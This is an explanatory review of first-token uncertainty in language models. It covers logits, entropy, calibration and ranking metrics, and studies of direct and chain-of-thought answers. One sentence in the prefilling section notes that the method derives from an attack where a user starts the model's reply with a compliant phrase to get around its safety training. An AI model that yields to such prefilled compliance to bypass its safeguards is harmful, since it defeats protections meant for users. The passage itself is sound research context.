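# First-token uncertainty in direct and chain-of-thought answers of language models

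## What is a first-token uncertainty signal?

First-token uncertainty measures how unsure a language model is of an answer, using the probabilities the model computes for the answer's first token. A language model is a program that continues text one token at a time, where a token is a word, a piece of a word, a digit or a punctuation mark. Before writing each token, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. If one token has nearly all the probability at the start of an answer, the model was unlikely to give a different answer. Uncertainty is higher when several tokens share the probability, because the model could easily have answered differently.

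Reading the first-token probabilities takes almost no extra computation, because the model computes them anyway. A common alternative is to have the model answer the same question many times and count how often the answers agree. Gabriel and Wang (2026) compared the two approaches in *The First Token Knows*. The agreement method needed ten extra answers per question, while the first-token score needed none. Their models answered directly, but many models now write out reasoning before they answer, which makes it much less obvious which token to look at or what its probability means.

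*Multiple Choice Questions* (Fu, Conde and colleagues, 2025) uses the following question as the worked example in its prompts. A car drives for 2 hours at 60 km/h and then for 3 hours at 80 km/h. What is its average speed: a) 70, b) 72, c) 75 or d) 74 km/h? The answer is b, since the car covers 360 km in 5 hours. Option a is the trap because it is the plain average of the two speeds.

The first prompt requires a direct answer, which is only the letter inside a short fixed wrapper of brackets and quotation marks. The second prompt requires the model to reason step by step, in at least three steps, and then give the letter in the same wrapper. In the worked example, the model adds 120 km to 240 km, divides by 5 hours to get 72 km/h, and only then answers b. This written reasoning is usually called a chain of thought, or reasoning trace.

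In that experiment, the models reasoned because the prompt told them to. Reasoning models do so unprompted because their developers used reinforcement learning, which rewards outputs that score well, to train them to produce long traces. *Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026) studied two large reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS.

### From logits to a confidence score

The network first computes a raw score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns these logits into probabilities by raising e to the power of each one and dividing each result by their sum. An example in Jurafsky and Martin's textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (2026) has a vocabulary of four tokens with logits 1.2, 0.9, 0.1 and −0.5. Softmax gives them probabilities of 0.44, 0.33, 0.15 and 0.08. Suppose the four tokens are the letters a to d.

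The model chooses each token either by taking the most probable one (greedy decoding) or by drawing one at random in proportion to the probabilities (sampling). A setting called temperature changes these probabilities by dividing every logit before the softmax. In this example, the leading option's probability rises from 0.44 to 0.59 at temperature 0.5 and to 0.95 at temperature 0.1, but the order of the options never changes. A top probability of 0.95 is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the temperature.

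Several scores can boil the distribution down to one number. The top probability is the simplest. The margin is the gap between the first and second options. Entropy takes in the whole spread:

H = −Σ p log p

Entropy is measured in bits when the logarithm is base 2. It is zero when one option has all the probability. For four options, its maximum is 2 bits, reached when each has a probability of one quarter. Dividing entropy by its maximum and subtracting the result from one gives a confidence value between 0 and 1. The scores can disagree, as the second and third rows below show.

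| Probabilities of four options | Top probability | Margin | Entropy (bits) | One minus normalized entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.44, 0.33, 0.15, 0.08 | 0.44 | 0.11 | 1.75 | 0.13 |
| 0.50, 0.50, 0, 0 | 0.50 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 0.50, and one sixth for each of the others | 0.50 | 0.33 | 1.79 | 0.10 |

The second and third rows have the same top probability, but margin and entropy rank them differently. The third row is more confident by margin because the gap between its top two options is larger. Entropy is lower in the second row, where two of the options have little or no probability, so that row is more confident by this measure.

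There is also the matter of finding the right token. In the car example the output opens with a bracket, which the prompt has dictated and which therefore carries no information about average speeds. Gabriel and Wang skip punctuation, whitespace and stock openings such as "Answer:" until they reach the first token with content. There they take the 100 most probable tokens, rescale their probabilities to sum to one, and compute 1 − H/log 100. (They did not try cut-offs other than 100.)

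In open-ended questions, even the right token may be only part of an answer. Asked who wrote *The Origin of Species*, a model will probably begin with "Charles", but the probability of "Charles" covers Dickens as well as Darwin. Conversely, "Washington" and "George Washington" are the same answer with different first tokens, so a spread of probability between those tokens may reflect wording rather than doubt about the fact. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, avoided both problems by listing the options under letters. Each option is then a single token, and the prompt includes all of them before the model answers. This is one reason so much of the research uses multiple-choice tests.

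A token probability is the probability that a model will write a given token. Toney-Wails and Wails (2025), in *Certain but not Probable*, asked GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-Chat to flip a coin. Both wrote "heads" every time, with a probability of about 1.0, although a fair coin has a 0.5 chance of landing heads. "Heads" is a valid reply, and the probability correctly describes what the model was going to write, but it isn't the chance of heads. The idea that a token probability measures confidence in a fact is therefore a hypothesis that needs testing against an answer key.

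Outsiders also see only part of the distribution. At the time of that study, OpenAI and DeepSeek returned at most the 20 most probable tokens, with the logarithms of their probabilities ("logprobs"). Toney-Wails and Wails combined the rest into one "other" token, so the entropies they calculated are probably slightly too low.

### Four places to read it

Let x be the prompt, r the full reasoning trace, r≤t its first t tokens, and a the first answer token. A reader can look for uncertainty in four places, each of which gives a different conditional probability.

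1. The first answer token of a direct answer: P(a | x). For the car question this is how the model divides its probability among the four letters with only the prompt to go on.
2. The opening tokens of the reasoning: P(r₁ | x), then P(r₂ | x, r₁), and so on. The worked trace begins "First, I need to calculate". The rivals of "First" are other ways to open a sentence, such as "To" or "The", and none of them is an answer option. What this position measures directly is uncertainty about how to start the working.
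3. The first answer token after the reasoning: P(a | x, r). By now the trace contains "72 km/h", and the model has to give the letter that stands next to that figure.
4. An answer token forced out partway: P(a | x, r≤t, f), where f is some inserted text that demands an answer on the spot.

Position 4 needs an intervention, known as forced or early answering. In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested whether the later sentences of a trace still affected the answer. They cut each trace at every sentence boundary, from no sentences to the full text. After each cut, they asked the model for the single most likely answer and read the probability of each option.

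Boppana and colleagues apply the same idea to reasoning models, but compute the softmax over only the logits of the four letters. The four probabilities therefore always sum to one, which is convenient but can mislead. Suppose that at that point the model puts 3% of its probability on A, 1% on the other three letters combined, and the remaining 96% on words that would continue the reasoning. The forced reading for A is then 0.75, its share of the probability on the four letters.

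Position 4 is close to position 1 when no reasoning is let through, and close to position 3 when all of it is. The positions are not identical because x includes the prompt's instructions, which differ. The same caution applies to comparisons between positions 1 and 3. In Fu and colleagues, the two prompts have different instructions and worked examples, in addition to the difference in the trace that follows.

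Not every model allows all four readings. According to OpenAI's *model guidance*, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna accept the reasoning effort "none", but GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol do not. Position 1 is therefore unavailable for GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol. Probabilities can also be missing. A user in the forum thread *Logprobs deprecated for gpt-5 models* wrote that OpenAI had not provided them for any reasoning model since o1-preview. DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS are well suited to such experiments because their weights are open, so anyone can download the models and read every logit.

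### Two things a score may predict

People use the word "confidence" both for an estimate of whether the model will answer a question correctly, P(correct | question), and for an estimate of whether a particular existing answer is correct, P(correct | question, reasoning, answer).

Suppose a model works through the car question ten times, with sampling, and six traces end in the correct answer, b, and four in a. The best estimate of its chance of solving the question is 0.6 for every trace, but the ideal score for an individual answer is 1 if it is b and 0 if it is a. Suppose also that the reading at position 3 is 0.99 in all ten traces, because each one arrived at a definite figure and the letter followed from it. That reading would be far too high as an estimate of the model's chance of solving the question, and it would not distinguish the correct answers from the wrong ones.

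The distinction goes back at least to Kadavath and colleagues. Their P(IK), for "I know", is the probability that the model will answer a question correctly when it samples at temperature 1. They trained an extra output on top of the model to predict it, and checked the predictions against the fraction of sampled answers that were right. Their P(True) is the probability the model gives that a specific proposed answer is correct. In *CALIBER*, Finlay, Kurien and colleagues (2026) extend both to reasoning models with a method that trains for both targets. They point out that the first target depends on the model as well as the question, since it is an average over that model's responses.

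For a direct answer to a multiple-choice question, the two targets are close because nothing comes between the question and the letter. If the model samples its letter at temperature 1, its chance of being right equals the probability it assigns to the right letter. The targets differ more when the model reasons first. Positions 1 and 2 come before the reasoning trace, so readings there can at most help forecast success on the question. Position 3 comes after the trace, so a reading there could in principle reflect the trace's quality. A reading at position 4 is conditioned on part of the trace.

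First-token uncertainty is poorly suited to predicting a reasoned answer. A model might split its probability evenly between 70 and 72 km/h when it answers immediately, yet get the right answer every time it writes out the calculation.

### Calibration and ranking

A score is calibrated if its values match the frequencies of being right. In the example that Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, give, a classifier makes 100 predictions with a confidence of 0.8 each, and 80 of them should be correct. The usual summary is the expected calibration error, or ECE. Sort the answers into bins by confidence, take the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and average the gaps, weighting each bin by its share of the answers:

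ECE = Σ (answers in bin ÷ all answers) × |accuracy in bin − average confidence in bin|

If 60 answers have confidence 0.9 and 48 of them are right, the gap is 0.1. If another 40 have confidence 0.6 and 22 are right, the gap is 0.05. The ECE is 0.6 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.08. The choice of bins affects the result, so small differences in ECE between papers deserve little weight. Guo and colleagues use bins of equal width, while Kadavath and colleagues use ten bins with equal numbers of predictions.

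Ranking is separate from calibration. A score ranks well if right answers tend to get higher values than wrong ones, whatever the values are. AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. If three right answers score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.6, and two wrong ones score 0.8 and 0.5, the right answer scores higher in four of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.67. Random scores give an AUROC of 0.5 on average. Dividing all the scores by ten would ruin their calibration without changing the AUROC.

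The Brier score is sensitive to both qualities. It is the average squared difference between the confidence and the outcome, counting a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0. Lower is better, and a constant confidence of 0.5 scores 0.25. Another version adds up the squared errors over all the answer options, so an even spread over four options scores 0.75. The Brier scores in Fu and colleagues, which run from 0.22 to 0.80, appear to be of this second kind, so they aren't directly comparable with scores of the first.

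Selective answering, where a system answers only if its confidence reaches a threshold and otherwise abstains, depends on ranking. Coverage is the share of questions the system answers, and risk is the share of those answers that are wrong. Raising the threshold lowers coverage and, if the ranking is good, also lowers risk. *The Cost of Reasoning* (Welch, Konuk and Smith, 2026) measures ranking quality with the prediction rejection ratio, which is the improvement over abstaining at random as a fraction of the improvement from a perfect ranking. The paper treats ECE as secondary because well-calibrated scores do not always rank well.

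For example, suppose two models both get 80% of their answers right. One assigns a confidence of 0.80 to every answer. The other assigns 0.95 to each right answer and 0.85 to each wrong one.

| | Always reports 0.80 | Reports 0.95 if right, 0.85 if wrong |
|---|---|---|
| ECE | 0 | 0.21 |
| Brier score | 0.16 | 0.15 |
| AUROC | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Expected errors at 80% coverage | 20% | 0% |

All the first model's answers fall into one bin, where confidence and accuracy are equal, so its ECE is perfect. But no threshold can separate its correct answers from its wrong ones. The second model has a poor ECE, yet a threshold of 0.9 removes every error.

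CoCA-lite, one of the methods that Finlay and colleagues tested on mathematics problems, behaved much like the first model. It is a simplified version of an earlier technique that trains a model to state its confidence in words before it answers. On a model with 30 billion parameters, it had an ECE of 0.023 and an AUROC of 0.508. Its accuracy was 0.828, and its Brier score was 0.143. A model with the same accuracy that always reported 0.828 as its confidence would have a Brier score of 0.828 × 0.172, or 0.142. Another method in the same test, DCPO-lite, had nearly the same ECE, 0.027, but an AUROC of 0.811.

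## How well does the first token of a direct answer predict whether the answer is right?

On short factual questions, first-token confidence ranks right answers above wrong ones about as well as sampling ten more answers and counting how many agree. It is much less reliable as a probability of being right, especially in chat models. On questions that need several steps, some models' confidence scores predict correctness barely better than guessing.

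### Calibration before and after post-training

Developers first train a language model to predict the next token in a large body of text, which produces a pretrained or "base" model. Post-training then turns it into an assistant. This usually includes instruction tuning, which trains the model on examples of requests and good replies, and often reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which rewards replies that people prefer.

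Kadavath and colleagues tested pretrained models with 800 million to 52 billion parameters on multiple-choice questions with lettered options. The largest models were well calibrated, even on logic questions that are difficult for language models. Calibration improved with model size and when the prompt included a few solved examples. But accuracy and calibration both got worse when the researchers replaced the last option with "none of the above", which even the largest model chose too rarely.

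Kadavath and colleagues also ran a quick test on models trained with RLHF. These looked badly overconfident, but raising the temperature to 2.5 largely fixed the problem on three tests. For example, if the leading option is 5 logits ahead of the only alternative, its probability is 0.993. Dividing the logits by 2.5 reduces the lead to 2 and the probability to 0.88. A single temperature could correct most of the overconfidence because it was fairly uniform. They warned that heavier reinforcement learning might distort the probabilities in ways that changing the temperature can't correct.

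According to *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails* (Müller, Popovič and colleagues, 2026), OpenAI's GPT-4 technical report (2023) also documented worse calibration after post-training. Calibration could also differ a lot between models from the same developer. In *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023), answers to US medical licensing questions that GPT-4 gave an average probability of 0.96 were right 93% of the time, while GPT-3.5's answers with a similar probability were right only 55% of the time.

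The most thorough early comparison of chat models is *Probabilities of Chat LLMs Are Miscalibrated but Still Predict Correctness* (Plaut, Nguyen and Trinh, 2024). It tested 14 models on questions from five multiple-choice datasets, in two wordings, and recorded the top token probability at the answer letter. Most of the models were clearly overconfident, and the more accurate ones were not noticeably better calibrated (the correlation between accuracy and calibration error was −0.21). However, the top probability was better at ranking right answers above wrong ones in the more accurate models (the correlation between accuracy and AUROC was 0.83). Falcon 7B got 29% of the questions right and had an average AUROC of 0.52, while GPT-4 Turbo got 87% right and had an AUROC of 0.86.

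Plaut and colleagues concluded that fine-tuning distorts the uncertainty information without erasing it. To demonstrate this, they used just 20 labeled questions to choose a threshold below which a model would abstain. Abstaining substantially improved scores when a right answer earned one point, an abstention earned nothing, and a wrong answer lost one or two points.

Direct preference optimization, which trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected replies, may be the part of post-training that harms calibration. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) compares three versions of the same 7-billion-parameter Mistral model, measuring calibration over the meanings of answers, not over first tokens. The base model and a version with supervised instruction tuning were better calibrated than a version that also had direct preference optimization. The paper's explanation is that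 the first two kinds of training use a "proper" loss, which a model minimizes by giving the true probabilities, while preference optimization does not. This is plausible, but three models from one family are weak evidence for it.

The chat format may also contribute. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) points out that earlier work had tested instruction-tuned models only in that format, so it was unclear whether they were miscalibrated in general or only when answering as the assistant. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) cites a finding by Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues that such models are significantly more confident in an answer presented as their own output than in the same answer from a user. First-token confidence is normally measured in the model's own turn, so this bias would raise it.

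### Gabriel and Wang's test on factual questions

Multiple-choice tests avoid the problem of free wording, but Gabriel and Wang tested the first token on free-form answers. They took 1,000 questions each from PopQA and TriviaQA, two collections of short factual questions, and gave them to instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 7B. The models had no documents to consult, and the prompt told them to use as few words as possible and not to explain. A larger Qwen model judged each answer against a list of accepted ones.

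Their score is one minus the normalized entropy of the 100 most probable tokens at the first token with content. Suppose three tokens have probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 and the rest have practically none. With natural logarithms:

H = −(0.7 log 0.7 + 0.2 log 0.2 + 0.1 log 0.1) ≈ 0.80

score = 1 − 0.80 / log 100 = 1 − 0.80 / 4.61 ≈ 0.83

The score is useful for comparing questions but hard to interpret by itself, because dividing by log 100 pushes most realistic cases towards the top of the scale. An even split between two tokens scores 0.85, although each has only half the probability, and an even split between ten tokens still scores 0.5. A score of 0.83 therefore does not mean that the answer has an 83% chance of being right.

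For comparison, Gabriel and Wang sampled ten more answers to each question at temperature 0.7. A separate model grouped the answers by meaning, and "semantic agreement" was the share in the same group as the original answer. They also measured agreement on the exact wording and on the first word alone, and asked each model to state its confidence from 0 to 100. The table gives the AUROC of each method, averaged over the three models.

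| | PopQA | TriviaQA | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-token confidence | 0.875 | 0.764 | 0.820 |
| Semantic agreement | 0.839 | 0.748 | 0.793 |
| Agreement on exact wording | 0.834 | 0.748 | 0.791 |
| Agreement on first word | 0.802 | 0.703 | 0.752 |
| Verbalized confidence | 0.705 | 0.695 | 0.700 |
| Share of answers right | 24% | 59% | 42% |

On average, first-token confidence predicted correctness slightly better than semantic agreement did. When the researchers repeatedly resampled the questions and recalculated this lead, it was statistically significant in only three of the six combinations of model and dataset: Mistral and Qwen on PopQA, and Qwen on TriviaQA. They therefore describe first-token confidence as matching semantic agreement while requiring about one eleventh as much generation.

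First-word agreement measures nearly the same thing as the first-token method. Counting how many of ten samples start with the same word roughly estimates a probability that the model has already computed exactly. Ten samples allow only eleven possible scores, so many questions tie. Part of the first token's advantage may be its finer scale.

Gabriel and Wang also found that first-token confidence correlates with semantic agreement, with correlations ranging from 0.54 to 0.76 and a mean of 0.67. Combining the two raised AUROC by an average of 0.021 over first-token confidence alone. This gain is small, as they say, but first-token confidence led semantic agreement by only 0.027. Sampling still adds information that the first token misses, particularly for Mistral on TriviaQA, where the combination raised AUROC by 0.045.

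The score might also have merely tracked answer length, since wrong answers tend to be longer. Its raw correlation with length was between −0.11 and −0.25. Once the researchers controlled for whether the answer was right, the correlation nearly disappeared on PopQA (−0.02 to −0.04). On TriviaQA, the score was still weakly correlated with length (−0.18 for Llama and −0.17 for Mistral).

All these results measure how well the score ranks right answers above wrong ones. An AUROC of 0.82 does not show how often answers with a score of, say, 0.9 are right, and that rate could easily differ between PopQA and TriviaQA because PopQA was much harder for these models. Gabriel and Wang accordingly say that anyone using the score must calibrate thresholds for their domain, a practical problem that also affects monitoring. Their evidence is limited to small models and short answers in English.

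### Where the first token misleads

The score cannot detect a wrong answer that the model is confident about. A model that strongly associates Australia with Sydney may give "Sydney" a probability of 0.95 when asked for the country's capital. Sampling wouldn't help much, because nearly all the samples would repeat the mistake. Gabriel and Wang don't expect the score to detect such errors, and they recommend retrieval, outside verification or human review where confident errors would be dangerous.

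Some false confidence may come from how common an answer is. Chen, Ju and Qi (2026) argue in *How Confident Is the First Token?* that in classification tasks models tend to favor labels that were frequent in pretraining, so low entropy on a common label is weaker evidence of understanding than low entropy on a rare one. They multiply the entropy by (1 − p)², where p is the label's prior probability, and then take a logarithm. With an entropy of 0.5, the product is 0.45 for a label with a prior of 0.05 and 0.125 for one with a prior of 0.5. This is a strange fix for overconfidence in common labels, because it lowers their uncertainty even further. It should help only where common labels really are easier.

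Stock openings cause a different error, because the first token's probability then reflects style. Chat models often begin with "Sure" or "Certainly". In *Diversifying RLVR Rollouts via First-Token Exploration* (2026), an instruction-tuned Gemma model with 31 billion parameters gave its most likely first token an average probability of 0.995 on GSM8K, a set of mathematical word problems. If that were read as confidence in the answer, the model would seem almost certain every time. Gabriel and Wang's rule for finding the first token with content would select "The" in "The capital is Canberra". They asked for very short answers, which probably kept this from happening often.

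A model looks less sure than it is when its probability is split among versions of the same answer. Suppose the answer "red" has a probability of 0.4 in lower case, 0.3 with a capital and 0.2 with a space in front, and "blue" has the remaining 0.1. The first-token score is 0.72 if these count as four separate tokens, and 0.93 if the three versions of "red" are added together first. *Language Model Probabilities are Not Calibrated in Numeric Contexts* (2024) adds up versions that differ in capitals and spaces, but states that this does not cover other ways of phrasing a reply.

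The opposite problem occurs when different answers share a first token, as with Charles Darwin and Charles Dickens. Gabriel and Wang did not test this separately, but it may have affected their results for Mistral on TriviaQA, where agreement on the first word had an AUROC of 0.632, against 0.718 for agreement on the exact wording. The later words evidently carried information about whether the answer was right. Adding semantic agreement to the first-token score also helped most for this model and dataset.

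### When the letter and the written answer differ

Option letters remove both of these problems but create another. The standard way to score a multiple-choice test is to take the letter with the highest probability at the first position. This gives an answer even if the model was about to write something else, such as "Sure" or a refusal. In that case, the letter may differ from the option the model later chooses in its text.

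*My Answer is C* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2024) measured how often the option predicted by the first token differs from the one chosen in the written reply. The study tested six chat models from the Llama 2 and Mistral families and trained a classifier to identify the chosen option in each reply. On MMLU, a test covering 57 academic and professional subjects, the two disagreed on 9.0% of questions for Mixtral, the best of the six, and on 51.4% for the smallest Llama 2 model, even when the prompt asked for only a single letter. On survey questions about public issues, the mismatch reached 66.2%. Refusals accounted for much of the mismatch, but a considerable part was unrelated to safety.

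The prompt could also affect the first-token letter more than the written answer. One version of the survey prompt showed the format with a dummy question that ended in "Answer: C". With this prompt, the largest Llama 2 model favored C at the first token about 85% of the time, compared with 32% when strictly instructed to begin with a letter. Its written answers were spread more evenly across the options.

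Similar accuracy can hide disagreement between first tokens and written answers on individual questions. Mixtral scored 66.3% on MMLU by its written answers and 65.9% by its first tokens, but the two gave different answers on about one question in eleven. The accuracy gap was larger for the smallest Llama 2 model, at 41.0% against 34.9%. The follow-up *Look at the Text* (2024) found that written answers were more robust to changes in the prompt where the two disagreed, and it strongly cautions against relying only on the first token.

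One remedy that takes little compute is prefilling, which means writing the beginning of the model's reply for it. *Improving LLM First-Token Predictions in Multiple-Choice Question Answering via Output Prefilling* (Cappelletti, Poppi and colleagues, 2025) adapts the idea from an attack in which a user starts the model's reply with a compliant phrase to get around its safety training. The method starts the reply with "Given the question and the possible options, my answer is:" and reads the next token, which in effect forces the model to answer before any reasoning.

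Prefilling is meant to fix two faults. In one, the model's most probable first token isn't an option letter at all. In the other it is, but only by accident, as when "A" begins the sentence "A possible answer could be C". The researchers tested eight models on 14 benchmarks. Four of the models show the effect on MMLU, where calibration error is a variant of ECE with adaptive bins:

| Before → after prefilling | Top token is a valid letter | Accuracy, comparing letters only | Calibration error |
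|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.5% → 99.3% | 63.1% → 68.4% | 0.206 → 0.129 |
| Qwen2 7B | 85.9% → 97.0% | 68.9% → 69.1% | 0.246 → 0.213 |
| Mistral Nemo 12B | 27.6% → 61.9% | 65.1% → 66.0% | 0.173 → 0.164 |
| Phi-4 14B | 10.7% → 41.2% | 76.4% → 79.7% | 0.187 → 0.167 |

In the Llama row, the model would have begun its answer with a letter on fewer than one question in ten before prefilling, yet the most probable letter was right 63% of the time. The small share of probability on the letters therefore still held a good deal of information about the right answer. Prefilling made that information easier to read, and was more reliable than adding an instruction to answer only with one of the options. On a set of easy science questions, the instruction reduced Llama's accuracy from 90.2% to 78.7%, while prefilling raised it to 94.7%.

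Prefilling only partly solves the problem. Even with it, Phi-4's top token on MMLU was a valid letter less than half the time. Llama's calibration error on OpenBookQA, a set of science questions, fell from 0.444 to 0.252, which is still large. Accuracy also dropped in some cases, for example from 77.5% to 64.3% for Gemma 7B on a test of moral decisions. And the prefilled token shows what the model would answer if it had to choose immediately, which may differ from what it would have told a user.

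### Recall and calculation

A factual question can often be answered by recalling one association, whereas the average-speed problem needs two products, a sum and a division. Sychev, Goncharov and colleagues (2025), in *When an LLM is apprehensive about its answers*, looked for a difference between these kinds of question. They gave four models about 12,000 questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with up to ten options per question. The models answered with the number of an option, and the researchers computed the entropy of the answer token. They also had another language model label how much reasoning each question required. The AUROC for predicting errors was:

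| | Qwen 72B | Qwen 1.5B | Phi-4 | Mistral Small 24B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All questions | 0.77 | 0.70 | 0.58 | 0.52 |
| Few reasoning steps | 0.79 | 0.71 | 0.59 | 0.58 |
| Many reasoning steps | 0.73 | 0.61 | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| Biology | 0.83 | 0.79 | 0.73 | 0.65 |
| Mathematics | 0.73 | 0.63 | 0.55 | 0.54 |
| Law | 0.69 | 0.58 | 0.50 | 0.57 |

According to the abstract, the relationship vanishes where reasoning is needed, with an AUROC of 0.73 for biology but 0.55 for mathematics. Both figures are for Phi-4. With the larger Qwen model, entropy had an AUROC of 0.73 on mathematics too. In all four models the signal was weaker for questions labeled as needing many steps, but only by 0.05 to 0.10, which is less than the differences between models. Law was also among the subjects with the weakest signal for three of the four models, so the need for calculation can't fully explain the pattern.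 The step labels also call for some caution because a model assigned them, not people.

Müller and colleagues made a similar comparison with more recent models, including base, instruction-tuned and reasoning versions. They used MMLU for factual recall, a science test, a multiple-choice version of GSM8K, and GPQA, a set of expert-level science questions that are hard to look up. After seeing three solved examples, each model had to answer with a letter. The researchers used that letter's probability as the model's confidence, after rescaling the probabilities of the four letters to sum to one. ECE was substantially higher on GSM8K and GPQA than on MMLU.

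Instruction tuning made ECE worse in most model families because many of the tuned models put nearly all the probability on one letter for almost every question, a pattern Müller and colleagues call polarization. The Mistral models were an exception. The base models were harder to measure because, on average, only 24% of their probability fell on the four letters before rescaling, compared with 99% for the instruction-tuned models.

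Polarization also complicates the finding about multi-step questions. If a model assigns every answer a probability of 0.99, its ECE is about 0.09 when it gets 90% of the questions right and 0.49 when it gets 50% right. Harder questions therefore raise ECE even if the probabilities stay the same, whether the questions involve calculation or obscure facts. Müller and colleagues recognize that accuracy dominates ECE here. The rise in ECE they found shows that the probabilities are misleading on hard questions, but it isn't strong evidence that reasoning in particular weakens the signal. Sychev and colleagues' AUROC values are more direct evidence on that point and suggest a moderate effect.

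Researchers also disagree about how much information survives instruction tuning. Müller and colleagues argue that a polarized model can no longer distinguish right answers from wrong ones, and that changing the temperature cannot restore this ability. But Plaut and colleagues found useful rankings in most of their chat models, and all three of Gabriel and Wang's models were instruction-tuned. Both views can be partly right, because a model that gives 0.9999 to right answers and 0.999 to wrong ones still ranks them perfectly, even though a calibration plot would put them all in the same bin. In some models, though, such tiny differences might be noise. Müller and colleagues' claim looks too strong as a general rule, but it is a good reason to check how well a particular model's scores rank its answers before using them.

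If calculation weakens the signal, a likely reason is that a model can do only a limited amount of computation before each token. When it works through the car problem step by step, it can write down 360 km and use that figure in the next step. To answer directly, it has to fit all the steps into the computation for a single token or use a shortcut.

This can go wrong in two ways. If the model has no useful shortcut, its probabilities may be close to even, and the top letter is a guess. A confidence of about 0.25 would then be well calibrated for four options, but it would be much the same for right and wrong guesses, so the AUROC would be near 0.5. The low confidence still suggests that the model might benefit from reasoning, and some systems use it as a trigger for that. The model may instead have a wrong shortcut, such as taking the plain average of the two speeds. It could then give 70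 km/h a probability of 0.95, because the shortcut leads clearly to that option, and the first token would give no sign of the error.

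## What do the first tokens of a chain of thought say about the final answer?

The first token of a reasoning trace determines how the text begins, so its probability is weak evidence about the final answer. Later tokens are more informative. On some tasks, the model's uncertainty across a few hundred of them predicts moderately well whether the answer will be correct.

On the average-speed problem, a model might open with "First" 97% of the time and with "To" otherwise, while 60% of its traces end in the right answer, b, and the rest in a. Its opening token would have an entropy of only 0.19 bits, although its answer would have an entropy of 0.97 bits. Another model might open with "First" half the time and "To" the other half, but always reach b. Its opening token would have an entropy of 1 bit, and its answer would have an entropy of zero bits.

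### How fixed are the openings?

In *Beyond the Opening*, Liu, Yan and colleagues (2026) sampled traces from three small models that DeepSeek had trained on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1. Four words ("Okay", "Alright", "To" and "First") began 92% to 97% of the traces on GSM8K and at least 99.8% of those on MATH-500, a set of harder competition problems.

*Diversifying RLVR Rollouts via First-Token Exploration* measured the probability of each model's most likely opener on GSM8K. It also forced each model to begin with either that opener or its 20th most likely one, then let it continue as usual.

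| | Average probability of top opener | Accuracy with top opener | Accuracy with 20th opener |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.739 | 70.8% | 68.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.653 | 87.7% | 85.4% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.773 | 92.5% | 90.3% |
| Qwen3.6 27B | 0.974 | 96.4% | 90.1% |
| Gemma 4 31B, instruction-tuned | 0.995 | 96.7% | 96.6% |

For Qwen2.5 7B, the 20th-ranked first token was about 50,000 times less likely than the top one, but starting with it lowered accuracy by only 2.3 percentage points. The rare first tokens included "Convert" and "Initially", which are reasonable ways to begin a solution.

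These tests compare different openers for the same questions, so they don't measure whether a model is less sure of its opener on questions it will get wrong. It might be, but when a model uses nearly the same opener every time, as Gemma does, its uncertainty about the opener can vary very little between questions.

Post-training probably explains much of this uniformity. The paper examines a common kind of reinforcement learning in which every token in a successful answer, including the opener, gets the same credit. The most frequent opener gets credit most often, and its probability rose steadily during training. The Gemma base model used more varied openers, and its accuracy fell from 70.0% with the top opener to 55.3% with the 20th. *Mid-Think* (2026) points to another cause. Developers fine-tune new models on text from existing reasoning models, including openers such as "Okay" and "Alright".

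Opening tokens also affect accuracy more when they make no sense. In *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (2026), the base model Olmo 3 7B solved 76.6% of MATH-500 problems when its answer began with a paragraph break. Adding one random token after the break lowered accuracy to between 33.3% and 47.1%, depending on the token.

### How an opener can change the result

The usual openers can still affect how long a model reasons. In Liu and colleagues' models, traces that began with "Okay" or "Alright" were much longer than those that began with "To" or "First", even when the researchers chose the opener.

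To test whether the first token affects a trace's length only by changing the early text that follows, Liu and colleagues replaced that token in an existing trace, kept the next 199 tokens, and had the model continue. On GSM8K, changing "Okay" or "Alright" to "To" shortened the rest of the trace from 1,461 tokens to 419 in the smallest model, while accuracy fell only from 88.6% to 86.3%.

The effect on accuracy was larger for harder problems. On MATH-500, the researchers took traces from the Llama model that began with "To" or "First", changed the opener to "Okay", and kept the next 49 tokens. The remaining reasoning grew from 337 tokens to 2,272, and accuracy rose from 58.6% to 78.1%. For this model, an even split between "To" and "Okay" would reflect uncertainty about how long it will reason, and therefore about its chance of answering correctly. But on a hard problem, a probability of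 0.99 for "To" would suggest a lower chance of a correct answer, so confidence in the opener still wouldn't measure confidence in the answer.

Liu and colleagues traced the effect to a small number of later positions. They compared the model's next-token probabilities under two different openers, keeping the text in between unchanged. The 10% of positions where the probabilities differed most accounted for roughly 69% to 82% of the total difference. When they stopped the model from attending to the opener at the most sensitive positions, the gap in length shrank by 51% to 96%.

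*Early-Token Confidence Predicts Reasoning Quality in Multi-Agent LLM Debate* (2026) offers some evidence that early confidence is also useful in debates between models. The models debated two sets of essays as an "Advocate" and a "Skeptic". The range of log-probabilities over the first three tokens, which reflects how steady a reply's confidence is at the start, was among the strong predictors of reasoning quality. The signal was weaker for the Skeptic. A debate reply may take a position in its first few words, unlike a reasoning trace that opens with "Okay", so this result may not carry over to reasoning traces.

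### Forking tokens

Some tokens in a trace determine the answer. *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation* (Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues, 2024) calls a token a forking token if replacing it with another likely token leads to a very different outcome.

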